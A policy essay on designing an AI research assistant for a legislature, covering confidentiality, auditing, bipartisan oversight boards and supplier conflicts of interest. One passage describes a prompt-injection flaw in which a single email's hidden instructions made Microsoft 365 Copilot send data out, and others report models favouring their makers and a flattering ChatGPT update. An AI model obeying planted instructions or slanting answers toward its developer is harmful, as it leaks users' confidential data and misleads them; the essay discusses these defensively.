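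The public site opened on 18 September 2018 (The Washington Times, 2018). The feared rise in confidential requests is hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Contrasting Views on Public Release of CRS Reports* puts requests for custom work at about 62,000 in one year before the law, and CRS produced 75,000 custom responses in fiscal 2024. Managers predicted an increase, but the two counts may not measure the same thing, and Congress has had many other reasons to ask more questions.

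### The German ruling

In Germany, the courts granted access to papers that research staff had written for individual members. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a defence minister, had resigned in 2011 after readers found plagiarism in his doctoral dissertation. A journalist asked the Bundestag for seven papers that its research services had prepared for him, along with a translation, because he had used them in the dissertation. In a second case, someone requested a paper on the search for extraterrestrial life and a UN resolution about UFOs. The Bundestag refused both requests, arguing that the papers belonged to members' parliamentary work, which Germany's freedom of information law does not cover.

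The judges disagreed on 25 June 2015, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Bundestag must grant access to documents drawn up by the Research Services* (2015). They treated research as an administrative task that comes before politics. A paper becomes part of parliamentary work only when a member uses it politically. The judges noted that the research services must be neutral, so staff could give a copy of the same paper to an opponent who made the same request.

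The court did protect the person who asked, because it considered access only to the papers, without the request form or anything else that identified the member. The public knew who had ordered the Guttenberg papers, but the court held that a former member could not use his mandate to escape public debate about how he had used the service. It left open whether a serving member might be entitled to use the work for a time before anyone else saw it.

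Thousands of requests followed. In January 2016 two campaigning groups opened a website that listed nearly 4,000 of the papers and helped people request them. The Bundestag gave in within weeks and initially put about 900 papers online (Greis 2016, *Bundestag stellt seine Gutachten ins Netz*). One paper not yet online explained how to take legal action against neighbours who sunbathe naked. A campaigner said that this was obviously a private matter, which is a fair argument for publication, but the example also shows how much a title can reveal.

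Since 18 February 2016, the Bundestag has published new papers from its research services by default. The member who requested a paper has exclusive use of it for four weeks, and the Bundestag never names that member, according to the research services' *Fragen zur Veröffentlichung von Gutachten der Wissenschaftlichen Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages* (2016). Staff check each paper before publication and withhold secret material.

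The court's reasoning suits a paper that would read the same no matter who asked for it, but not a CRS memo that helps a member prepare arguments for her bill, since her opponent could hardly use a copy. Four weeks is also too short for an investigation that takes a year. A legislature could sensibly publish an assistant's general background material, such as bill summaries, and keep everything written for one office private until that office releases it.

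### The Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office

In May 2025 President Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. A senior Justice Department official was therefore claiming authority over a service that members consult when they investigate the Justice Department. A Library employee told Publishers Weekly (2025) that giving the executive access to what members were researching would be "an incursion". CRS also had a database of every question every member had asked for the past 50 years, according to a Rolling Stone article quoted in The Week's *Is Trump trying to take over Congress?*.

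Three House Democrats asked the Library of Congress's inspector general to investigate a possible transfer of congressional data to the executive branch (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *Morelle, DeLauro, Espaillat Request Library of Congress Inspector General Investigate Improper Communications*, 2025). Mause, a Baltimore Sun reporter, quoted their concern about "inappropriate requests for information", including confidential communications between congressional offices and the Library. None of these accounts reported that the administration had obtained a member's questions.

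The courts are still deciding who controls the Library. Trump officials also tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office there, and she sued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court let her stay in her job for now but did not decide whether a president can remove Library officials, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. A legislature designing an assistant should assume that control of its records could change hands. Regularly deleting most old questions would prevent anyone from handing over a 50-year history of them.

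Hackers are a more ordinary danger. In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) confirmed that someone had broken into its network. The Washington Post reported that officials suspected a foreign actor and feared that messages between congressional offices and CBO's analysts had been exposed. Such messages can include a draft bill whose sponsor wants a cost estimate before anyone else sees it. The Senate's security office warned staff that the intruders might use stolen emails to write convincing fake ones.

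In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features, such as writing and summarising tools, on the work devices of its members and staff. Some of these features sent data to outside cloud services for tasks the devices could have done themselves, according to an internal email reported by Politico. The Parliament's technicians did not know how much data was leaving, so they kept the features off while they found out. Switching them off first was reasonable, though some people will get around the restriction by using their own phones.

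### Where an AI service can expose a question

When the senator's aide types the question about the drug company into an assistant, copies of it may soon exist in several places.

The AI supplier usually logs a lawmaker's question to help fix faults and catch misuse. Many suppliers keep these logs for about 30 days, and authorised employees may read a conversation that a safety filter has flagged. Lawmakers will set off these filters more often than most people, because they write laws about nerve agents, terrorism and child abuse. A legislature can avoid much of this with a closed deployment, an AI system whose inputs and records stay under the legislature's control by contract or by technical design. Technical design is safer because the supplier's employees can't read a question that was never stored, whereas a contract can only forbid them to read it.

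If the supplier trains future models on users' conversations, a question may also survive in those models after its log is deleted. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including people's names and phone numbers. Business contracts normally rule out such training, but personal accounts often don't. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans to let it train on their chats and keep them for up to five years. An assistant for lawmakers should never be trained on their questions, even with the names removed, because removing the name from a question like "Could my committee subpoena this company?" doesn't hide much.

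Offices can also see into each other's work if the system shares memory between them. In March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Reply speed can also hint at what others have submitted. To save money, suppliers store part of the work done on a prompt and reuse it when the same text comes in again, which makes the reply slightly faster. Chenchen Gu and colleagues reported in 2025 that seven suppliers had shared these stores between customers, so one customer could in principle find out whether another had sent a particular text. For a legislature, a shared store could reveal that someone had already submitted a leaked draft.

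Each office therefore needs its own memory, files and stored prompts, and the assistant should never mention that anyone else has asked about a topic. A tester can easily check this separation by putting an invented detail, such as a bill with a nonsense name, in one office's files and then asking about it from every other account.

Web searches are easy to overlook because the aide doesn't write them. An assistant may turn her question into a search for "subpoena unpublished trial results" plus the company's name, and send it to an outside search engine. If the assistant then opens a page on the company's website from the legislature's network, the company's records may show the visit. The legislature should keep local copies of statutes, bills and hearing records so that most questions need no outside search. For the rest, the assistant can show the aide the search terms before sending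 them and let her remove the company's name.

Web pages and emails can also contain hidden instructions that make an assistant send data out. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker do this with a single email that the user didn't have to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. A legislature can limit the damage from similar flaws in the future by not letting the same session both read private files and contact outside sites.

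### Court orders and other legal demands

On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after a user deleted it. Under the order, it had to keep the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep new chats ended in late September, but Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

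The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most software that companies had built on OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing. So a sensitive chat that an aide with a personal subscription deleted in June could still have been on OpenAI's servers in August. A promise to delete chats after 30 days protects well against hackers, but a court can suspend it. The supplier should keep no copy after sending the answer, and the office should store whatever it needs in its own files.

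A legislature also has to hear about a demand for its records in time to resist it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the director of CRS decides how to respond to demands for records of its work for Congress, and takes the Speech or Debate Clause into account. An AI company's lawyers have no such duty and may not realise that an account belongs to a senator. In 2023 a special counsel investigating the attack on the Capitol demanded several senators' phone records. Verizon handed over the records it held. AT&T told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had asked about the legal basis for the demand, and that the special counsel then dropped the matter.

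Under US law, courts cannot bar a supplier from telling a Senate office about a demand for the office's data. A contract should go further and require the supplier to notify the office and the legislature's lawyers before it hands anything over, give them time to object, and disclose no more than the final order requires.

### What the House and Senate require

The House set its first data conditions in June 2023, in a memo reported by Axios. Staff could use only the paid version of ChatGPT, with its privacy settings on so that the service did not save chats or train on them. They could paste in only text that was already public. In March 2024 the House banned Microsoft's Copilot because it might leak House data to unapproved cloud services, and it lifted the ban only after Microsoft offered a version for government. The House still keeps sensitive information out of general use.

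The Senate's memo approving Copilot for official data said that whatever staff shared with it would stay in Microsoft's government cloud, under the same controls as other Senate data. Neither chamber appears to have published its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long suppliers keep a question, which of their employees can read it or whether they must report a subpoena.

Individual offices can be stricter. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, prohibits staff from entering confidential committee material, unpublished bills or internal discussions of strategy, and instructs them to use general examples in place of real political situations. This is prudent for an ordinary chatbot, but a research service exists largely to answer questions about unpublished bills, and an aide who has to disguise her bill will get a vaguer answer. Disguise also protects less than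 it seems to, because three general questions about subpoenas, clinical trials and a committee's powers together reveal roughly what the original question would have.

### How to check answers without reading the questions

If the assistant keeps no records, nobody can find out whether it gives worse answers to one party. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* calls parliaments "prime targets for cyberattacks" and says their AI systems must be auditable. Security and auditability conflict here because the logs most useful to an auditor are also the most attractive to hackers.

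Removing names from the log doesn't keep lawmakers anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. A member of Congress would be far easier to identify, because the member's district and committees are publicly known.

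Synthetic test questions, such as the paired prompts that measure slant, avoid the problem because they contain nothing from a real office, so testers can publish them in full with the answers. But testers find only the faults they think to look for. If aides start asking the assistant to compare handwritten amendments and nobody has written a test for that, testers won't notice the errors.

Sampling real answers can catch such surprises. The system picks answers at random and passes each one on only if the office that received it agrees. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For an error that affects one answer in a thousand, the chance falls to 14%.

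Requiring consent makes the sample less random, though. For example, if the assistant gets 2% of routine questions and 10% of sensitive ones wrong, and a fifth of all questions are sensitive, its true error rate is 3.6%. But if offices refuse to share anything sensitive, the error rate in the sample will be about 2%. Auditors should publish how many requests the offices refused, and write extra test questions on subjects that members are likely to withhold. An aide who spots a mistake should also be able to submit that one exchange without sharing the rest of her history.

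Aggregate statistics look like the safest choice because they contain no questions at all. This invented monthly report shows the problem:

| Topic | Questions | Offices that asked |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 412 | 61 |
| Health care | 388 | 58 |
| Immigration | 271 | 44 |
| Housing | 165 | 30 |
| Copper smelter closures | 14 | 1 |
| All topics | 1,250 | |

The country has one copper smelter, and everyone knows whose district it is in. A local reporter could work out that the member is preparing for the smelter to close, perhaps before the workers have heard anything. Deleting the row would not help if the report uses the same topics every month, because readers would see which topic was missing and could subtract the other four counts from the total of 1,250 to get 14.

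A rule that hides any topic with fewer than ten questions would fail too, because one office asked all 14 questions about smelters. The minimum has to apply to the number of offices asking. The legislature could merge smelters into a broader topic, such as industry, with 96 questions from 17 offices. But if it also split the figures by party and only one of the 17 offices belonged to the smaller party, that office would be exposed again. Figures on how each party fares should therefore come from synthetic questions, and statistics on real use should leave party out.

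The permanent log should contain only the date, the model version, whether each quotation matched its source, and how many downloads failed. It should omit even the names of the documents the assistant opened, since a list of three statutes and a company's annual report can reveal as much as the question. The list of searches printed under each answer should be stored only with the office's own copy of the exchange. The office can encrypt that copy with a key only it holds, so that an auditor who wants to read the exchange has to ask the office.

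## Who should control, check and correct the assistant?

A board with equal numbers from each main party should approve an AI assistant's written instructions, every change of model and the rules for correcting mistakes, but the board should have no power over particular answers. The US Congress has tried two ways of protecting its experts from political pressure, and neither protected them completely. It promised the Congressional Research Service (CRS) independence by law, and it put the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a bipartisan board.

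### A promise in law and a board of politicians

The part of the U.S. Code that provides for the research independence of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) also gives the Librarian of Congress power over the service. The Librarian chooses the CRS director, after consulting a joint committee of Congress, and CRS needs the Librarian's approval for its budget request. Its independence therefore depends on the Librarian, whom the president appoints.

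This mattered little until President Trump fired the Librarian in 2025. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian, told staff that Congress had not yet given them any direction, according to Roll Call (2025). R Street's *The Library of Congress is the Latest Front in the Fight* noted that the Republican leaders of both chambers expressed concern about the president's appointments. According to an analysis in Lawfare, however, the president can probably fire a Librarian under existing court rulings.

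In June 2026 the House passed a bill, sponsored by Representative Morgan Griffith, that would let House and Senate leaders appoint the Librarian of Congress. It still needed enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). The bill would protect CRS from presidents, but congressional leaders also have reasons to dislike some of CRS's answers.

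OTA answered to a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair passed between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board could appoint a director for up to six years or remove one early, and the director sat on the board without a vote.

Each party had six votes on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so neither could approve a study alone. Graves (2018), in *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress*, argues that this let either party reject politicised work and made it hard for an industry to capture OTA. The even split also let either party block an honest study it found inconvenient, since a tied vote fails. Graves also acknowledges that some legislators tried to manipulate OTA in its early years.

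### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year. Its last full budget was $21.3 million, or perhaps 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

Symbolism is the best supported explanation for OTA's closure. The new majority had promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress, and closing OTA let it say that it had eliminated a whole agency. Graves quotes David Mason, a Heritage Foundation scholar, who told House appropriators that OTA did "good work and useful work". Mason still wanted to abolish it, because cuts in Congress would make other cuts easier. An AI assistant with its own name and budget line would be just as convenient to cut, so a legislature should fund it as part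 of a service that members already depend on.

Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, said that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of other agencies. This explanation is weaker, because an amendment to move OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), with $15 million and 50 fewer jobs, should have satisfied anyone worried mainly about duplication. The CRS history of OTA is inconsistent about whether the House adopted the amendment, but the final law closed OTA without it. Packard's complaint would apply more strongly to an official assistant, because House offices already have four approved chatbots. The assistant would need to offer something those lack, such as answers that both parties have tested.

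OTA's assessments were slow and expensive. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts the cost of a typical one at $500,000 by the early 1990s. Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House science committee, complained that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. An assistant avoids this delay unless its board insists on approving answers.

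Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, partly because of its reports on missile defence. Speaker Newt Gingrich described its staff as largely liberal Democrats. But several senior Republican senators, including Orrin Hatch and Chuck Grassley, supported OTA, and it wasn't the only agency cut. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998. The perception of bias probably made OTA easier to close without being the main reason. Giving the parties equal seats on a board evidently doesn't reassure members who never see the board at work, so an assistant's board should publish its test results for each party.

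Peter Blair, the former OTA assistant director, gave Statecraft the explanation most useful for an assistant. OTA's supporters were mostly committee leaders. According to Tudor and Warner, about a quarter of its studies were for committees chaired by members of its own board. When one director listed future priorities, committee chairs on the board objected because the list would compete with their own requests. Then about a third of Congress turned over at once, and the new members didn't know what OTA was.

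A symbolic cut succeeded because few ordinary members had anything to lose. A first-term member's office should be able to use an assistant in its first week, on the same terms as a committee chair. The board should have no say in whose questions come first.

### Should a legislature rent, run or train a model?

The simplest arrangement is for a legislature to pay an AI company for access to its model. The legislature can also run a model on computers it controls. Some companies might license a commercial model for this, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced. A third option is to train a model further on legislative data, as CRS has proposed.

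| Arrangement | Cost | Quality | Independence | Risk of an unannounced change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model under contract | Low at first, but the supplier can raise it | Usually the best available | Weak, because the supplier controls the model | High, unless the contract fixes the version |
| Commercial or open-weight model run by the legislature | Computers and specialist staff | Good, though open-weight models usually trail the best commercial ones | Stronger, but the developer's training choices remain | Low, because staff decide when to install a new version |
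| Model trained on legislative data | Highest, and much of it recurs with each new model | Better on procedure, perhaps, but likely to date quickly | Strong, but still shaped by the model it started from | Low |

Suppliers can use low prices to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for a dollar, and OpenAI made a similar offer to executive agencies. Wilson proposed side-by-side trials for congressional agencies, partly to stop them from committing to one supplier too early.

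Unannounced changes have already caused trouble. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers in March 2023 and again in June. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, although the product's name stayed the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. Users noticed the flattery because it was crude, but an aide would be much less likely to notice if the assistant began to describe tax bills a little differently.

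Running a model locally prevents such surprises, but it doesn't remove a slant the model already has. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In September 2025, US government evaluators reported that models from one of these companies, DeepSeek, repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The evaluators work for a rival government, but a legislature can repeat the comparison with its own questions.

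Training a model on legislative data might teach it how bills amend statutes, which general models may struggle with. Wilson opposes custom models bought through long contracts because they would be out of date before staff could use them. In March 2023, for example, the financial company Bloomberg announced a model trained on its own large archive. Within months, other researchers found that the general-purpose GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tasks they compared.

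For most legislatures, the best choice now is to rent the model but own the documents it searches, its instructions and the test questions. First Branch Forecast argues that AI needs complete, well-organised official data, and reports that some CRS reports are not available even to congressional staff. Putting those reports online would help under all three arrangements and would still be useful after a legislature changes supplier. A second model on the legislature's own computers could handle the most sensitive questions, such as those involving a draft subpoena, where keeping the material in the building is worth some loss of quality.

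### When the supplier has a stake in the bill

House staff can use Claude to analyse AI bills, and Claude's maker has drafted one. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
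- The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.
- Federal law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) said the draft was much weaker and read as though business interests had won. Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, at length. Cimino said policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as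 a bill, and that the draft had gone to a small number of offices.

Companies give legislators draft text all the time, and Cimino's explanation is plausible. The new difficulty is that an aide may ask Claude to compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Claude could accurately say that the draft "lets the government block dangerous models" or that it "makes the government win a court case before blocking a model", but the first description makes the draft sound much tougher.

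Switching to another supplier doesn't solve the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support federal rules that would override state AI laws. That August, OpenAI's president helped back a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group. Comparing suppliers' models may help on questions where the suppliers disagree, but they may all want the same thing on other questions, such as who is liable when a model causes harm.

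Esben Kran and colleagues (2025) tested models from five companies for manipulative behaviour, using 660 prompts, and concluded that some models favoured their developers' own products. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that models used as graders tended to prefer text they had written themselves. Neither finding comes from the analysis of bills, and neither shows that Claude would favour a bill backed by Anthropic or that ChatGPT would favour one backed by OpenAI.

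A legislature could test whether a model favours its maker by attributing one clause, such as the court requirement, in turn to the maker, a rival company, a senator and nobody. The model would fail if its summary became more favourable when the maker was named. But a model can also recognise its maker's policies without a name, so testers should include clauses that help or hurt the maker and have analysts check the summaries against the text.

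Even a model that passes should show a warning above any answer about a bill that affects its supplier's business. A human specialist should write the first draft of any comparison that a committee will rely on, because a reviewer who starts from the model's framing may keep it.

### Pressure from the executive

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told executive agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model or their test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier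 may have to pay for removing the model.

The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued guidance that December. It told agencies to put the principles into their contracts, obtain basic documents about each model and its permitted uses, and give users a way to report answers that broke the rules.

Supporters could point to a real failure in 2024, when Google's image generator changed the race of historical figures and the company apologised. They also argued that the government shouldn't pay for a model that puts an ideology ahead of the facts. Critics replied that officials would decide what counted as ideology. The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left, and it gives no example from the right. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist what he considered political pressure.

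The two principles are close to what a legislature should want. The danger is that the administration enforces them, so a supplier afraid of losing contracts has a reason to avoid answers that annoy the administration, including true ones. A later president could use the same power to push suppliers in the opposite direction.

Neither the order nor the guidance binds Congress, but both could affect the models Congress buys. A supplier that makes one version for government will naturally adjust it for the executive branch, by far the larger customer. Congress might then investigate an agency with a model tuned to satisfy that agency's boss. A contract should therefore require the supplier to disclose any change made for another government customer that also affects the legislature's version. The legislature should test that version with questions critical of both the current and previous administrations.

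### What the board should control

Each party's leaders should choose that party's board members. At OTA, the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore formally appointed everyone, including the minority's members. In 1995 the House didn't formally appoint anyone, so only the senators remained. To prevent a repeat, existing members should keep their seats until their parties replace them.

Giving each party equal seats on the board suits Congress better than a parliament with eight parties, where a party with five members would have as much power as one with 200. In such a parliament, major decisions could require separate majorities of the government's and the opposition's members on the board.

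The board would have three main powers.

**It would approve the assistant's instructions and publish them.** These are the standing directions the model receives before each question, such as when to state a conclusion. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. In July, after another change, Grok praised Hitler. Publication helps outsiders find the cause of a problem, but somebody still has to test each change before it reaches users.

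**The board would approve each new version of the model.** The contract should fix a dated version and require plenty of notice before the supplier retires it. Suppose that the majority party, the minority party and the research service each write 200 test questions. The current version answers 170 in each set acceptably, or 85%. A new version answers 192 of the majority's questions acceptably, 192 of the service's and 150 of the minority's. The overall score rises to 89%, but the score on the minority's questions falls to 75%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the board should reject the update until someone has explained the drop.

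If the vote is tied, the old version should stay in use unless there is an urgent security fault. In that case, the assistant's director should be able to switch to the last safe version and explain the decision to the board afterwards.

**It would set the rules for complaints.** Anyone should be able to challenge a public answer, but only the office that received a private answer should be able to submit it for review. A workable process has four steps:

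1. The complainant identifies the claim and says what is wrong with it.
2. An analyst who had no part in the answer checks the claim against its sources, normally within two working days.
3. The analyst corrects an error, rewords a misleading sentence or explains why the answer stands.
4. The assistant's staff publish any correction to a public answer with its date and reason, and keep the old text available.

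For the flood warning bill described earlier, a good correction would be short:

> This summary was corrected on 14 July. It originally gave the maximum federal share as 75%, the figure in the introduced bill. The version reported in June sets it at 65%.

The staff also have to reach offices that received the same error in private. The limits on record-keeping prevent them from knowing which offices those are, so they can send every office a notice describing the error. Software that each office controls can then search that office's saved answers and flag any that need correcting.

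The director should report to the board each year, as the director of CRS does to the joint committee, and include the number of complaints from each party and their results. The board should look for a slant if reviewers uphold far more of one party's complaints. A difference in the number of complaints made is weak evidence on its own, because one party may be better organised.

### If a party leader demands a withdrawal

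Suppose seven weeks before an election, the assistant's public page on tax says that a higher top rate would probably not slow growth by much. The majority leader's office calls the page partisan and wants it taken down. CRS withdrew Hungerford's tax report in similar circumstances, then cited confidentiality when asked whether any office had requested the withdrawal.

Under the process above, the director would treat the demand as a complaint. The page would stay up with a note that it was under review. If the leader's economists showed that the page ignored a good study, the analyst would add the study and change the conclusion if necessary. If they objected to a loaded phrase, the analyst would replace it. If they only disliked the conclusion, the page would stay as it was, with a link to their objection if they wanted one.

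The director should also publish the name of any office that demands the withdrawal of a public answer. Confidentiality exists to protect members' questions, so it need not cover these demands. People who report errors should be able to stay anonymous, because a junior aide might otherwise hesitate to point out a wrong number.

Sometimes the staff will have to remove a page immediately, for example if it contains classified information or a constituent's medical records. They should leave a dated notice in its place. Board members from both parties should review the removal within a few days, in private if necessary.

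If the majority leader published and attacked an answer given privately to a minority member, the staff should check the claims without confirming who asked for the answer.

The leader could still threaten the assistant's budget. No complaints process can prevent that, because a legislature can always stop paying for its advisers. But with a public record, the leader would at least have to defend the threat, and a service that most members use every day would have more defenders than OTA did.

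### The case for reforming the human services first

The American Governance Institute's *Reimagining CRS In the AI Era* (2026) urged Congress to press CRS for more timely analysis, more usable data and tools built around what members and staff need. The institute's newsletter, First Branch Forecast, argued ahead of the June 2026 hearing that hardly anyone has watched congressional staff do research, so nobody knows whether CRS's products meet their needs. It added that Congress gains very little if AI helps CRS write more reports that aides don't have time to read.

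The newsletter also blames management. In 2023 the CRS staff union described the service's leadership as a "five-alarm fire", and the director left two months after the hearing. In the newsletter's view, some of the old culture survives under her successor. Managers who fear complaints from members would probably write instructions for an assistant that reflect that fear.

Tudor and Warner similarly argued that Congress as a whole already had plenty of expert information but had lost the capacity to absorb it. Between 1985 and 2015, staff numbers fell by 29% at CRS and by 35% on congressional committees. In the Congress of 2013–2014, roughly 40% of major legislation bypassed committees, where members would normally use expertise. Tudor and Warner proposed a new Congressional Futures Office that would work closely with members and staff and meet immediate needs, such as a quick technical analysis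 of a draft bill. They wanted it to serve members broadly, to avoid OTA's dependence on a few committee leaders.

Their brief predates ChatGPT, and a good assistant could now do some of that quick analysis. It can also help an overworked aide absorb a long report, which weakens the claim that more information is useless. But it can't make party leaders send a bill to committee or give an aide the years of experience she needs to recognise a bad answer.

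Congress should start with the CRS reforms that an assistant depends on: putting the missing CRS reports online, observing how aides look for answers, and protecting analysts who reach unwelcome conclusions. It should not wait for a full reform of CRS, because aides already use chatbots and will keep using them with whatever safeguards they happen to have. Protecting analysts costs almost nothing, and those who check the assistant's answers will need that protection from their first day.
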